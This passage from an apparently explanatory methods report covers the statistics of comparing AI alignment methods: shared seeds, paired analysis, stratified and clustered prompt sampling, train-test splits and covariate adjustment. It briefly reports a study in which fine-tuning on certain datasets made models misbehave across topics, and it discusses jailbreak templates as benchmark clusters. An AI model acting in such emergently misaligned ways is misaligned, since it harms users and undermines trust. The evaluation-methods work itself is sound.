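Giving two methods the same seed number does little to guarantee that their runs share random variation. In the Greek experiments, the seed set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. But if method A trains on single answers and method B on pairs of answers, the same seed shuffles two different lists, and the runs may have no shared variation to cancel when they are compared.

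The programs may also use their random numbers for different things. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) simulated births and maternal deaths with and without a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth. Sharing a seed made the two scenarios' results correlate, but the correlation was higher with true common random numbers than with a single central generator. With a central generator, one extra draw in one scenario changes which number every later event receives. The same would happen if method A drew extra numbers to initialise a larger adapter before shuffling its data. Researchers can prevent this by using separate generators for initialisation, data order and answer sampling.

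The correlation in the childbirth simulation was also higher when the programme reached 10 per cent of mothers than when it reached 90 per cent. A shared seed probably helps least when two alignment methods are very different.

With a shared data order, both methods see the same examples at the same stage of training. Whether this makes their results correlate has to be measured. It seems to have little effect in long pretraining runs, since even Chang's reruns with the same seed and data order agreed barely more than runs with different seeds. Alignment training is much shorter, so a shared order may matter more there.

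A shared base checkpoint has a better-documented effect. If researchers trained both methods on each of several base checkpoints from one data recipe, and both methods responded to the checkpoints in the same way, the correlation within pairs could reach the 0.63 that Chang's variance shares imply. Pairing by checkpoint doesn't help with the six runs in the example, because they all start from the same one. Run 1 of A has no more in common with run 1 of B than with run 2 of B, unless they share a seed that affects the results.

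Two runs can also share an earlier stage of training, for example when researchers fine-tune a model once and then continue training it in two ways. Any luck in the first stage carries over into both results.

Even a perfect correlation helps little if one method varies much more than the other. In the value-preference study by Liu and colleagues, GRPO varied about five times as much as DPO between seeds when training OLMo. A perfect correlation would reduce the standard deviation of the difference between one GRPO run and one DPO run only from 0.065 to 0.052, because DPO varies too little to cancel most of GRPO's variation.

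### Two studies with matched seeds

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to turn another model's internal activations back into text. They first used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, which rewarded reconstructions that preserved the original text's content. A judge model scored from 0 to 1 how well questions about the gist and details of the original text could be answered from the reconstruction.

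They repeated both stages with five seeds and calculated the gain from DPO within each seed. On average, the gist score rose by 0.089 (standard deviation across seeds 0.010) and the detail score by 0.070 (standard deviation 0.009). With five pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the gist gain runs from about 0.077 to 0.101.

Each DPO run starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the same seed, so the two models in a pair share a fine-tuning run as well as a seed number. The design is therefore well suited to estimating what DPO adds to fine-tuning, but it does not show how precisely one could compare DPO with a method that had its own separate first stage.

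The five seeds also help in judging smaller differences in the same study. Zhao and colleagues tried several reward formulas with one run each, and two of them had gist scores of 0.344 and 0.334. If each gain has a standard deviation of 0.010, the difference between two independent gains has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a gap of 0.010 could easily be chance.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, matched their runs to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning on the prompts was enough to cause misbehaviour, whatever the answers. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured how much eight kinds of misbehaviour increased on other topics. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a benign control with the same prompts, settings and seed, but harmless answers. The increase in the controls was near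 zero, while the most susceptible model averaged 0.565 across the harmful datasets, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result.

Matching the seeds and prompts removes a possible bias, but Domingues and colleagues go too far in saying that training randomness can't explain a difference between a model and its control. When the answers differ, the two models receive different updates from the first step, and seed 0 may suit one dataset better than the other. The batches may also differ, because the number of examples per training step depends on their average length, which changes with the answers.

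One seed per dataset also provides no second pair to show how much the difference varies between seeds. The published intervals resample only the test items, so the paper describes the gaps between models in its ranking as lower bounds on the total uncertainty. Seed variation hardly matters for the contrast between 0.565 and nearly zero, but it matters a great deal for two models that scored 0.236 and 0.220, even though their intervals do not overlap.

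### The cost of pairing

Sharma writes that pairing loses nothing when the correlation is zero. That is nearly true with his 22 seeds but not with three. An unpaired analysis of $n$ runs per method estimates the noise from $2n-2$ degrees of freedom, whereas a paired analysis has only $n$ differences and $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With less information about the noise, the 95 per cent interval needs a larger multiplier, the critical value $t$ of Student's distribution. If both methods have standard deviation $s$ between runs, the half-widths are

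$$t_{2n-2}\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\quad\text{unpaired}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{n-1}\,s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}\quad\text{paired}$$

The paired interval is narrower only if

$$\rho>1-\left(\frac{t_{2n-2}}{t_{n-1}}\right)^2$$

With five pairs this is 1 − (2.306/2.776)², or 0.31, and with three pairs it is 1 − (2.776/4.303)², or 0.58. (The calculation treats the estimated standard deviations as correct.)

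| Pairs of runs | Critical value, unpaired | Critical value, paired | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.776 | 4.303 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.306 | 2.776 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.101 | 2.262 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.018 | 2.080 | 0.06 |

With three runs per method, as in the example, and the 400 prompts treated as fixed, the standard error is 3.0 points and the unpaired interval extends 8.3 points either side of the estimate. If the researchers pair the runs by seed and the seeds have no common effect, the interval extends 12.9 points either side. Pairing by base checkpoint would be more promising. If the correlation is 0.63, as Chang's data suggest, the interval would be about 27 per cent narrower than the unpaired one with five checkpoints, but only about 5 per cent narrower with three.

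A few pairs of runs can't show whether the correlation is high enough for pairing to help. If five pairs have an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.96. Researchers have to choose the analysis in advance, based on what the runs share or on earlier experiments, because picking whichever analysis gives the narrower interval produces too many false positives.

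Sharing seeds and analysing the runs in pairs are separate decisions. With three runs per method and no evidence of a strong correlation, researchers can use the same seeds for A and B and still plan an unpaired analysis. If the seeds affect both methods in the same direction, the unpaired interval will be wider than necessary, which is a safe mistake. It would be too narrow only if the correlation were negative, for instance if data orders that made A stricter made B more lenient.

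## How should unequal and related prompts be sampled, split and weighted?

Real safety tests don't fit the example's assumption that its 400 prompts are independent draws from a single population. Models refuse some kinds of request far more easily than others, and many prompts reword the same request or reuse the same jailbreak template.

A *stratum* is a category of prompts that researchers define in advance and sample separately, such as requests disguised as fiction. Every stratum appears in the test, in a proportion that the researchers choose, which makes the result more precise. A *cluster* is a group of related prompts that enter the test together, such as paraphrases of one request. A test contains only some of the possible clusters, and scores within a cluster tend to move together, so the prompts carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts would. Researchers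 who ignore clusters report intervals that are too narrow.

### Sampling each category separately

Suppose 80 per cent of harmful requests are plain and 20 per cent are disguised, and a model complies with 5 per cent of the plain ones and 50 per cent of the disguised ones. Its overall compliance rate is 14 per cent. If researchers draw prompts at random and collect one answer to each, a single score has a variance of 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120. Some of that variance arises because the number of disguised requests differs from sample to sample. A sample of 400 contains 80 on average, but a sample with 100 would have an expected compliance rate of about 16 per cent.

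Researchers can remove this source of error by sampling each stratum separately and combining the averages:

$$\hat\mu=\sum_h W_h\,\bar y_h\qquad\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\sum_h\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of stratum $h$ in the population, $\bar y_h$ its average score, $S_h^2$ the variance of scores within it and $n_h$ the number of prompts drawn from it. (The variance formula assumes that the strata are much larger than the samples.)

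Under *proportional allocation*, the sample has the same mix as the population, so $n_h=nW_h$ and the variance becomes $\sum_h W_hS_h^2/n$. In the example, the variance per prompt falls to 0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.088. *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, takes more prompts from strata where scores vary more. It sets $n_h$ proportional to $W_hS_h$, which gives the smallest possible variance, $\left(\sum_h W_hS_h\right)^2/n$.

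| Plan for 400 prompts | Plain | Disguised | Variance per prompt | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 320 | about 80 | 0.120 | 1.73 |
| Proportional | 320 | 80 | 0.088 | 1.48 |
| Equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 0.081 | 1.42 |
| Neyman | 254 | 146 | 0.075 | 1.37 |

Neyman allocation gives a sample with a much higher proportion of disguised requests than the population, so an unweighted average of the 400 scores would be about 21 per cent. Applying the weights $W_h$ corrects this to 14 per cent. When answers in some strata cost more to collect or judge, the best plan also divides each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per prompt (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026, *TS-Neyman*).

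The gain from stratifying depends on how much the strata differ. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of an image classifier from small labelled samples. They used ten strata based on how likely the classifier was to be right. Compared with simple random sampling, stratifying reduced the mean squared error about tenfold on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

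Neyman allocation can do worse than simple random sampling because researchers have to estimate $S_h$ first, whereas proportional allocation practically never does worse. If they try ten plain requests in a pilot, there is a 60 per cent chance that the model refuses all ten. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns every remaining prompt to the disguised stratum. The researchers would then estimate a rate of zero for plain requests and an overall rate four points too low.

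Morikawa and colleagues found that rules of this kind could have over ten times the mean squared error of the ideal allocation when pilots were small. They propose choosing prompts one at a time, each time drawing a plausible variance at random for every stratum. A stratum with few observations has a wide range of plausible variances, so it still gets sampled occasionally. If that method is too complicated, sampling equal numbers from each stratum is a reasonable choice in this example because it needs no pilot and loses little precision.

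Researchers who have already drawn a simple random sample can still sort the prompts into strata and weight each stratum by its share of the population, provided they know those shares. This is called *post-stratification*. With 400 prompts, its variance is less than 1 per cent higher than that of proportional allocation.

Post-stratification also helps when prompts drop out unevenly. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite benchmark questions in many writing styles and discarded any version that had lost necessary information. Each style kept a different mix of easy and hard questions, so the paper weighted the scores to restore the original mix of difficulty.

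### Strata in a paired comparison

When methods A and B answer the same prompts, pairing cancels the extra difficulty that disguised requests have for both. Sampling the strata proportionally can then remove only the variance that comes from A's lead differing between strata. If the lead is 10 points larger on disguised requests, that variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0016 per prompt. The difference between two checkpoints in the main example has a variance of 0.405 per prompt, so proportional sampling would reduce it by less than half a per cent.

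Neyman allocation can still help, provided that $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the difference. For scores of 0 or 1, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives its variance as

$$\sigma_D^2=p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two compliance rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores.

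Suppose half of all prompts concern copyright and half concern fraud. Each model complies with half of the copyright requests, mostly the same ones, so $\rho$ is 0.9. Each complies with a tenth of the fraud requests, independently of the other, so $\rho$ is zero.

| | Copyright | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one model's score | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.22 | 0.42 |
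| Share of prompts, if based on the score | 62% | 38% |
| Share of prompts, if based on the difference | 35% | 65% |

Splitting the prompts evenly gives a variance of 0.115 per prompt. Allocating them by the score increases it to 0.140, while allocating them by the difference reduces it to 0.105.

### How weights change the estimand

SORRY-Bench, the safety test that Fraser and colleagues used, has ten unsafe requests in each of 44 risk categories. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) designed it with equal numbers because earlier datasets contained about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, although failures on self-harm can be just as serious. A model's score is therefore the average of its 44 category rates. It doesn't measure the share of real users' harmful requests that the model would fulfil, because that share depends on how often each kind of request occurs.

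The two quantities can rank methods differently. Here is an invented case with three categories:

| | Share of real requests | A complies | B complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80% | 4% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 15% | 14% | 6% |
| Animal-related crimes | 5% | 18% | 6% |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **12.0%** | **7.0%** |
| **Average with real-world weights** | | **6.2%** | **8.4%** |

B is safer by five points with equal weights, but A is safer by about two points with real-world weights. Both averages are correct, so more prompts or training runs would not settle which method is safer. If the two rarer categories were equally common, A would be safer whenever fraud made up more than two thirds of requests.

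Weights also affect rankings in tests of general ability. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 304 models on tasks in Chinese and ranked them under several weighting schemes. One model was 8th in a balanced ranking and 32nd when professional tasks counted for more. Many models had similar scores, though, so a small change in score can move a model many places.

Weighting categories by their real-world frequency suits a developer who wants to predict how many harmful answers a model will give. But the frequencies are hard to estimate, and attackers can switch to whatever kind of request works. Equal weights don't rely on these frequencies, but they depend on how the designers drew the categories. Splitting fraud into tax fraud and investment fraud, for example, would double its weight relative to the other categories. Researchers could also weight categories by severity, but they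 would have to judge how many fraudulent emails are as bad as one set of instructions for self-harm.

Researchers should choose their weights before seeing the scores and publish the rate for each category, so that readers can apply their own weights. However, reweighting a small test makes its average less precise. With ten prompts in each of the three categories, the average under the real-world weights is about as imprecise as an equally weighted average of 15 prompts, because it depends mostly on the ten prompts about fraud.

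### Standard errors for related prompts

The usual standard error assumes that each prompt's score is independent of the others. Miller recommends a clustered standard error when prompts come in related groups. For a paired comparison it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(D_{i}-\bar D)\Big)^{2}}$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between the two models' scores on prompt $i$, $\bar D$ is the average difference and $c$ runs over the clusters. The formula adds up the departures from the average within each cluster before squaring them. If A does unusually well on every paraphrase of a request, those departures add up to a large number. If the departures within a cluster are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the usual standard error.

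Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of single models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it was a tenth larger.

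To plan a test, researchers can use the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of $m$ prompts it is

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\cdot\mathrm{ICC}$$

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. If a test has 400 prompts, made up of 100 requests each worded four ways, and the ICC is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the test is as precise as one with 160 unrelated prompts.

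Even a tiny ICC matters when clusters are large. Kotawala compared the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, pairing each model with the next in the ranking. He called a pair unresolved if the test had too few questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the two models. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when he treated the questions as independent.

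He then treated the subjects as clusters of about 859 questions each. The median design effect was 1.88, but two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5, and both became unresolved. A third pair, with a design effect of 11.5, was already unresolved. For the pair at 31.5, an ICC of only 0.036 raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. The gaps in these pairs came largely from particular subjects.

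It is debatable whether subjects should count as clusters here. Every version of the test contains the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, so for a claim about those subjects they are strata, and the differences between them add no sampling error. They are clusters only if the claim extends to subjects outside the test. The choice of clusters matters greatly, because when Kotawala grouped the questions into four levels of difficulty instead, all nine pairs became unresolved. But any sensible test includes both easy and hard questions, so that result is weak evidence about sampling error.

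Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, showed that the same groups of problems can act as clusters or strata, depending on the sampling plan. He sorted the maths problems in MATH-500 into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each sample took all its problems from 12 of the groups (as clusters), ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 58 per cent of the time. When he kept the mix of groups fixed (as strata), the intervals contained it 99 per cent of the time.

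### Benchmarks with few sources

Many benchmarks derive hundreds of problems from a few sources. GSM-Symbolic, for example, makes many variants of each school maths problem by changing the names and numbers in a template. Qiu tested a small maths model on repeated samples of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the model's score across samples was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

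The ICC within templates was about 0.74, so doubling the variants per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2 per cent. Doubling the number of templates would reduce it by almost 30 per cent.

Clustered standard errors don't fully solve this problem, because the variation between clusters can't be estimated reliably from only a few of them. With ten templates, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score 51 per cent of the time, and intervals from resampling whole templates contained it 85 per cent of the time. Qiu also drew samples of 40 tasks from a single project in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Resampling projects gave intervals that never contained the true score, because each sample had only one project to resample.

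A better solution is to estimate the ICC from other data, such as the published results of earlier models, and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93 and 98 per cent on the concentrated samples from both benchmarks. It worked less well for estimating the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76 per cent. The lower coverage matters for safety tests that measure whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

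In a jailbreak test, the templates are the sources, so applying ten templates to 40 requests produces 400 prompts from only ten sources. A method that happens to resist two of those templates especially well could gain a large lead that would disappear with ten different templates.

### Paraphrases as clusters

SORRY-Bench has 440 basic requests and 20 altered versions of each, including slang, misspellings, translations and ciphers. That makes 9,240 prompts in 440 clusters of 21. If the ICC were 0.3, the design effect would be 7, and the full set would give the same precision as 1,320 unrelated prompts.

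Altered versions of a prompt still help when the claim covers different ways of asking. Truong and colleagues rewrote questions from three benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 invented people and found that style noticeably changed the scores of all ten models they tested. Most styles lowered performance, and some did so for nearly every model. In a paired comparison of A and B, this effect cancels out only if the style lowers both scores equally. Language models wrote the rewrites, so real users' writing may have different effects.

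Adding wordings can't make up for having few scenarios. Suppose an evaluation of honesty has two scenarios, each in 26 wordings. With an ICC of 0.5, the 52 prompts give about as much information as four unrelated ones, and no number of extra wordings would raise that above four. Researchers who can collect 52 answers would do better to write 52 scenarios.

When a verdict changes after a prompt is reworded, the change is weak evidence that the wording matters, because Larsen's verdicts often changed between answers to the same prompt. To measure the effect of wording, researchers need several answers to each wording, including the original, and a check that scores differ more between wordings than within them.

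If the only goal is to compare A and B, it is simpler to average the scores across all wordings of a request and treat each request as one unit. When every request has the same number of wordings, this gives essentially the same standard error as the clustered formula. Researchers who already plan to collect five answers per request could use a different wording for each. This averages over differences between wordings with little extra work, but the effect of wording can't then be separated from random variation between answers.

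### Splitting training and test data

Strata and clusters also matter when researchers divide one pool of prompts into training and test sets. A *stratified split* divides every category in the same proportion, so both sets have the same mix of categories. A *grouped split* keeps related prompts in the same set, so a model isn't tested on near copies of its training prompts.

Suppose a pool contains 500 harmful requests in four wordings each, and researchers randomly put 20 per cent of the 2,000 prompts in the test set. Over 99 per cent of test prompts would then have a paraphrase in the training set, because the chance that a test prompt's three other wordings all land in the test set too is less than 1 per cent. If method A memorises its training examples better than method B, it could look safer on this test without refusing more unseen requests.

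A grouped split prevents this by moving whole requests. If 100 of the 500 requests are disguised, though, a random test set of 100 requests could easily contain anywhere from 13 to 27 disguised ones. With the compliance rates used earlier, that alone would change a model's score by about six points between one extreme and the other. Researchers can avoid both problems as follows:

1. Put prompts in the same group if they share an original request, are translations of each other or have nearly identical wording.
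2. Assign each group to a category.
3. Within each category, randomly choose 20 per cent of the groups for the test set. In this case that means 80 plain and 20 disguised requests, with all their wordings.

Stratifying without grouping can cause leakage, as Qiu found in his own study. GSM-Symbolic's three difficulty levels all derive from the same 100 questions. He first split the templates separately within each level, into a pilot set for estimating the ICC and a second set for checking his predictions. In each split, 28 to 37 of the original questions appeared in both sets.

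Splitting by original question instead hardly changed the ICC for single attempts, but the estimate for success within 16 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.28. The new pilot set also contained fewer distinct questions, which may explain part of that fall.

Searching for exact duplicates misses related prompts that are worded differently. Only 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests exactly match one in the ten datasets that Xie and colleagues drew on. But they rewrote requests into a uniform style, so a developer who uses those datasets could still train on near copies of other test items. Comparing prompts by meaning finds more of these near copies, but researchers then have to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as related.

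Jailbreak prompts are harder to split because each belongs to two groups, its request and its template. Splitting by request leaves the same templates in the training and test sets, which is fine if the claim is about new requests with known jailbreaks. A claim about new jailbreaks requires splitting by template. To test new requests with new templates, researchers have to split by both and discard every prompt that combines a training request with a test template or the reverse. If they hold out 20 per cent of each, 64 per cent of the prompts remain for training and 4 per cent for testing, and the other 32 per cent are discarded.

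## What can covariate adjustment add, and when does it bias the comparison?

Researchers can use what they know about the prompts to stratify the sample before they test a model. *Covariate adjustment* uses such knowledge after testing to correct average scores for chance differences in a measured property, the *covariate*. The covariate could be how often earlier models complied with a prompt or, for a training run, the base checkpoint's compliance rate before alignment training.

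Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, explains covariate adjustment with a 1937 study of leaves. To estimate the average surface area of a plant's leaves, a researcher weighed every leaf but measured the area of only a few, because weighing was quick and measuring area was slow. If those few were lighter than average, their average area was probably also below the plant's average, and the researcher could correct the estimate upwards.

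### How much precision a covariate adds

Adjustment replaces each score $Y$ with

$$Y-\theta\,(X-\bar X)$$

where $X$ is the covariate, $\bar X$ its average over all units and $\theta$ the assumed change in $Y$ per unit of $X$. The corrections average zero over all units, so any $\theta$ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance of an adjusted score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\theta^2\operatorname{Var}(X)-2\theta\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

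The variance of $Y-\theta X$ is lowest at $\theta^*=\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)/\operatorname{Var}(X)$, the slope of the regression line. At that value, the variance is $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance, roughly the same reduction as doubling the sample, while a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91 per cent. A rough guess at the slope is often good enough, since any $\theta$ between zero and twice $\theta^*$ reduces the variance.

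Sampling only one answer per prompt limits how strongly a covariate can correlate with the outcome. In the calculation from Chang's jailbreak data, a single answer had a reliability of 0.46. Even a covariate that gave the model's exact compliance probability on every prompt would correlate with its single answers at only √0.46, or 0.68. The compliance rates of a model from another pretraining run would correlate at about 0.55 and remove 30 per cent of the variance.

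Simulation researchers call $X$ a *control variate*. Companies that test changes to their websites use the same formula with users' earlier behaviour as $X$. In *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing*, Zhang, Wan and Qin (2025) prove that the formula gives practically the same estimates as adding $X$ to a regression.

### Freedman's objections and Lin's answer

Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, argued that random assignment does not justify the assumptions behind regression. The usual regression model assumes that a treatment changes every subject's response by the same amount and that responses are linear in the covariate. If either assumption is wrong, adjustment can make an estimate less precise, even in a large experiment. Adjustment also adds a bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

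The usual standard error can be too large or too small. In one of Freedman's examples, which compares two of three treatments, the true variance of the difference is 6/n, where n is the number of subjects, but the regression formula gives 8/n. If responses to the third treatment vary less, the formula gives 5/n, although the true variance is still 6/n.

Adjustment can make a comparison worse. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign 900 of 1,000 prompts to a model from method A and the other 100 to a model from method B. The covariate is the rate at which earlier models complied with each prompt. A's compliance rises by one point for each point increase in this rate, while B's does not depend on it.

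By chance, the covariate averages five points higher for A's prompts than for B's. A's score is therefore half a point higher than it would be on all 1,000 prompts, while B's score is correct. An ordinary regression fits one slope to both methods, and because A supplies nine tenths of the data, that slope is about 0.9. The regression therefore subtracts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points from the difference between A and B, which changes it from half a point too high to four points too low.

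Lin showed that this problem disappears in large samples if the regression includes a method-by-covariate interaction, which gives each method its own slope. In the example, this correctly subtracts half a point from A's average and nothing from B's. With separate slopes, adjustment cannot reduce precision in a large sample, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. For the standard error, Lin recommends the sandwich estimator, which does not assume that scores vary equally for all subjects.

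A single slope is safe when there are two groups of the same size. If each model had answered 500 prompts, the correction to A's average would be too small and the correction to B's would be unnecessary, but the two errors would cancel in the difference. Freedman showed that this protection can fail with three treatments, so a study of three alignment methods should use separate slopes even if the groups are the same size.

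Lin wrote on a World Bank blog that people often took Freedman's critique to mean that adjustment is a bad idea. Adjustment does occasionally make estimates less precise in practice. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ByteDance, which used a single slope estimated from all users, adjustment more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1 per cent of experiments. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) treats Lin's solution as a special case of a method that also allows predictions more flexible than a straight line.

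Lin's standard errors apply to the subjects in the experiment. If the prompts are a sample from a larger population, Zhang, Wan and Qin show that the variance needs an extra term:

$$\frac{(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2\operatorname{Var}(X)}{n}$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two slopes and $n$ is the total number of prompts. Another sample would contain more or fewer of the prompts on which A and B differ most, and this term accounts for that. With slopes of 1 and 0, 1,000 prompts and a covariate with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would amount to a standard error of almost one point on its own.

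### When both methods answer the same prompts

In the main example, pairing has already cancelled the difficulty of the 400 shared prompts, so adjusting for it doesn't change the difference between the methods. The standard error may still shrink if A's lead depends on difficulty, because the regression attributes part of the scatter in the paired differences to the covariate. The smaller standard error is valid for a claim about these 400 prompts, but it is too small for a claim about all prompts of this kind because it omits the term that Zhang, Wan and Qin add.

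Covariate adjustment can reduce the variance of the estimated difference if the researchers know the covariate's average in a much larger pool of prompts and adjust the difference to that average, but the reduction would be small here. The paired difference between two checkpoints has a variance of 0.405 per prompt, of which only 0.04 comes from A's lead varying between prompts. A covariate that explained half of that 0.04 would reduce the total variance by about 5 per cent.

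Adjusting for difficulty is more useful when the two methods' models are answering different prompts, for instance when A's and B's models each serve a random half of real users. Researchers who can choose the prompts should use the same ones for both methods, because pairing also cancels shared difficulty that the covariates don't measure.

### Adjusting for the base checkpoint with few runs

Suppose the six runs started from six different base checkpoints, and the researchers had measured each checkpoint's compliance rate before alignment training. If A happened to get the more compliant checkpoints, adjusting for this rate would make the comparison fairer. The drawback is that the slope used for the adjustment has to be estimated from the same six runs.

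Estimating one slope reduces the degrees of freedom from four to three, which raises the critical value for a 95 per cent interval from 2.776 to 3.182. Errors in the slope also add noise whenever the two groups differ on the covariate. With $n$ runs per method and a normally distributed covariate, this multiplies the variance by $1+1/(2n-4)$ on average, which is 1.5 for three runs. By this approximation, adjustment narrows the interval only if

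$$\rho^2>1-\frac{(t_{2n-2}/t_{2n-3})^2}{1+1/(2n-4)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the covariate and the final score within each method.

| Runs per method | Critical value, unadjusted | Critical value, adjusted | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.776 | 3.182 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2.306 | 2.365 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 2.101 | 2.110 | 0.26 |

With three runs per method, adjusting for a covariate that would halve the variance in a large experiment leaves the confidence interval about as wide as it was without adjustment. Fitting a separate slope for each method would be worse, because it leaves only two degrees of freedom and so raises the critical value to 4.303. Lin's guarantee does not apply here because it requires groups much larger than the number of covariates.

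Researchers can keep all four degrees of freedom by fixing the slope in advance. If they set it to 1, they analyse how much each run changed its base checkpoint's score, which reduces the variance whenever the true slope is above one half. They could also take the slope from earlier experiments. A wrong value would reduce precision but would not bias the comparison.

It is unclear how well a base checkpoint's score predicts the result of alignment training. A pretrained model that has never learned to refuse may comply with nearly every request, so the covariate would hardly vary. Applying both methods to each base checkpoint is a better design if the researchers have enough compute.

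### When people label only some of the answers

Human labels are expensive, but a judge model can score every answer. Adjustment can combine the two, with the human label as $Y$ and the judge's score as $X$. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) applies this to *win rates*, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's.

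Suppose a judge compares 2,000 pairs of answers and prefers A's answer in 58 per cent of them. People label 200 random pairs and prefer A's answer in 54 per cent, but the judge preferred it in 62 per cent of those same pairs. The labelled pairs were apparently more favourable to A than usual. With a slope of 0.5, the adjusted win rate is

$$54-0.5\times(62-58)=52\text{ per cent}$$

Even a badly biased judge doesn't bias this estimate, because the calculation uses only the difference between the judge's two averages. Estimating the slope from the same labels does add a small bias, but Zhou and colleagues found it to be negligible. If the judge has scored far more pairs than people have labelled, the share of human labels saved is $\rho^2$. The table shows the average savings Zhou and colleagues found on two collections of human preferences.

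| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork after fine-tuning on human labels | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Skywork on comparisons between other models, so it had not seen answers from the model under evaluation. Even the largest saving implies a correlation of only about 0.5 between the judge's verdicts and people's. The method saves some human labels but is far from replacing them. When they used GPT-4's verdicts alone, the error was much larger.

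*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a general framework for the same kind of correction. The original version fixes the slope at 1, and a later version, PPI++, estimates it. A slope of 1 can increase the estimate's variance when the judge is weak. If human and judge scores have equal variance and correlate at 0.35, the increase is 30 per cent, whereas the best slope reduces the variance by 12 per cent.

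Human labels can also remove a judge's bias against one method's style. If the judge mistakes many of method A's long refusals for compliance, labels on a random sample of A's answers will show it. The researchers have to label answers from both methods and correct each average separately, because applying the same correction to both would leave the bias in the difference.

### Gains from sampling and gains from correction

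A judge's scores can also guide which answers people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much a correction adds when the scores have already been used this way. They used three datasets of human preferences and one in which people had checked whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. Every item already had a human label, so they could simulate evaluations that used only a quarter of the labels and compare the results with those from the full set.

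The reference procedure sorted the items into ten strata by judge score, sampled each stratum in proportion to its size and averaged the human labels. Compared with this procedure, sampling without the scores gave a mean squared error 7 to 62 per cent higher on the preference data, and more than twice as high for many of the question-answering systems.

After this stratification, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1.00 to 5.27 per cent. Liu, Zou and colleagues calculated that correction with all the human labels, which no real evaluation would have. Without score strata, a fitted correction reduced the error on the preference data by 5 to 38 per cent.

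The gains from stratification and covariate adjustment overlap because both use the judge scores. Items in one stratum have nearly equal scores, so $X-\bar X$ is close to zero and the adjustment has little left to correct. Fitting a separate slope in each of the ten strata even increased the error on the preference data by 3 to 9 per cent, because each slope was estimated from few labels. Fogliato and colleagues had found a similar overlap for image classifiers.

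Researchers who have not yet collected labels can stratify the items by judge score and average the human labels. Correcting the estimate with judge scores, as prediction-powered inference (PPI) does, is most useful when the labels come from a simple random sample. A study showing that PPI needs far fewer labels than averaging over such a sample does not show that PPI would beat stratification.

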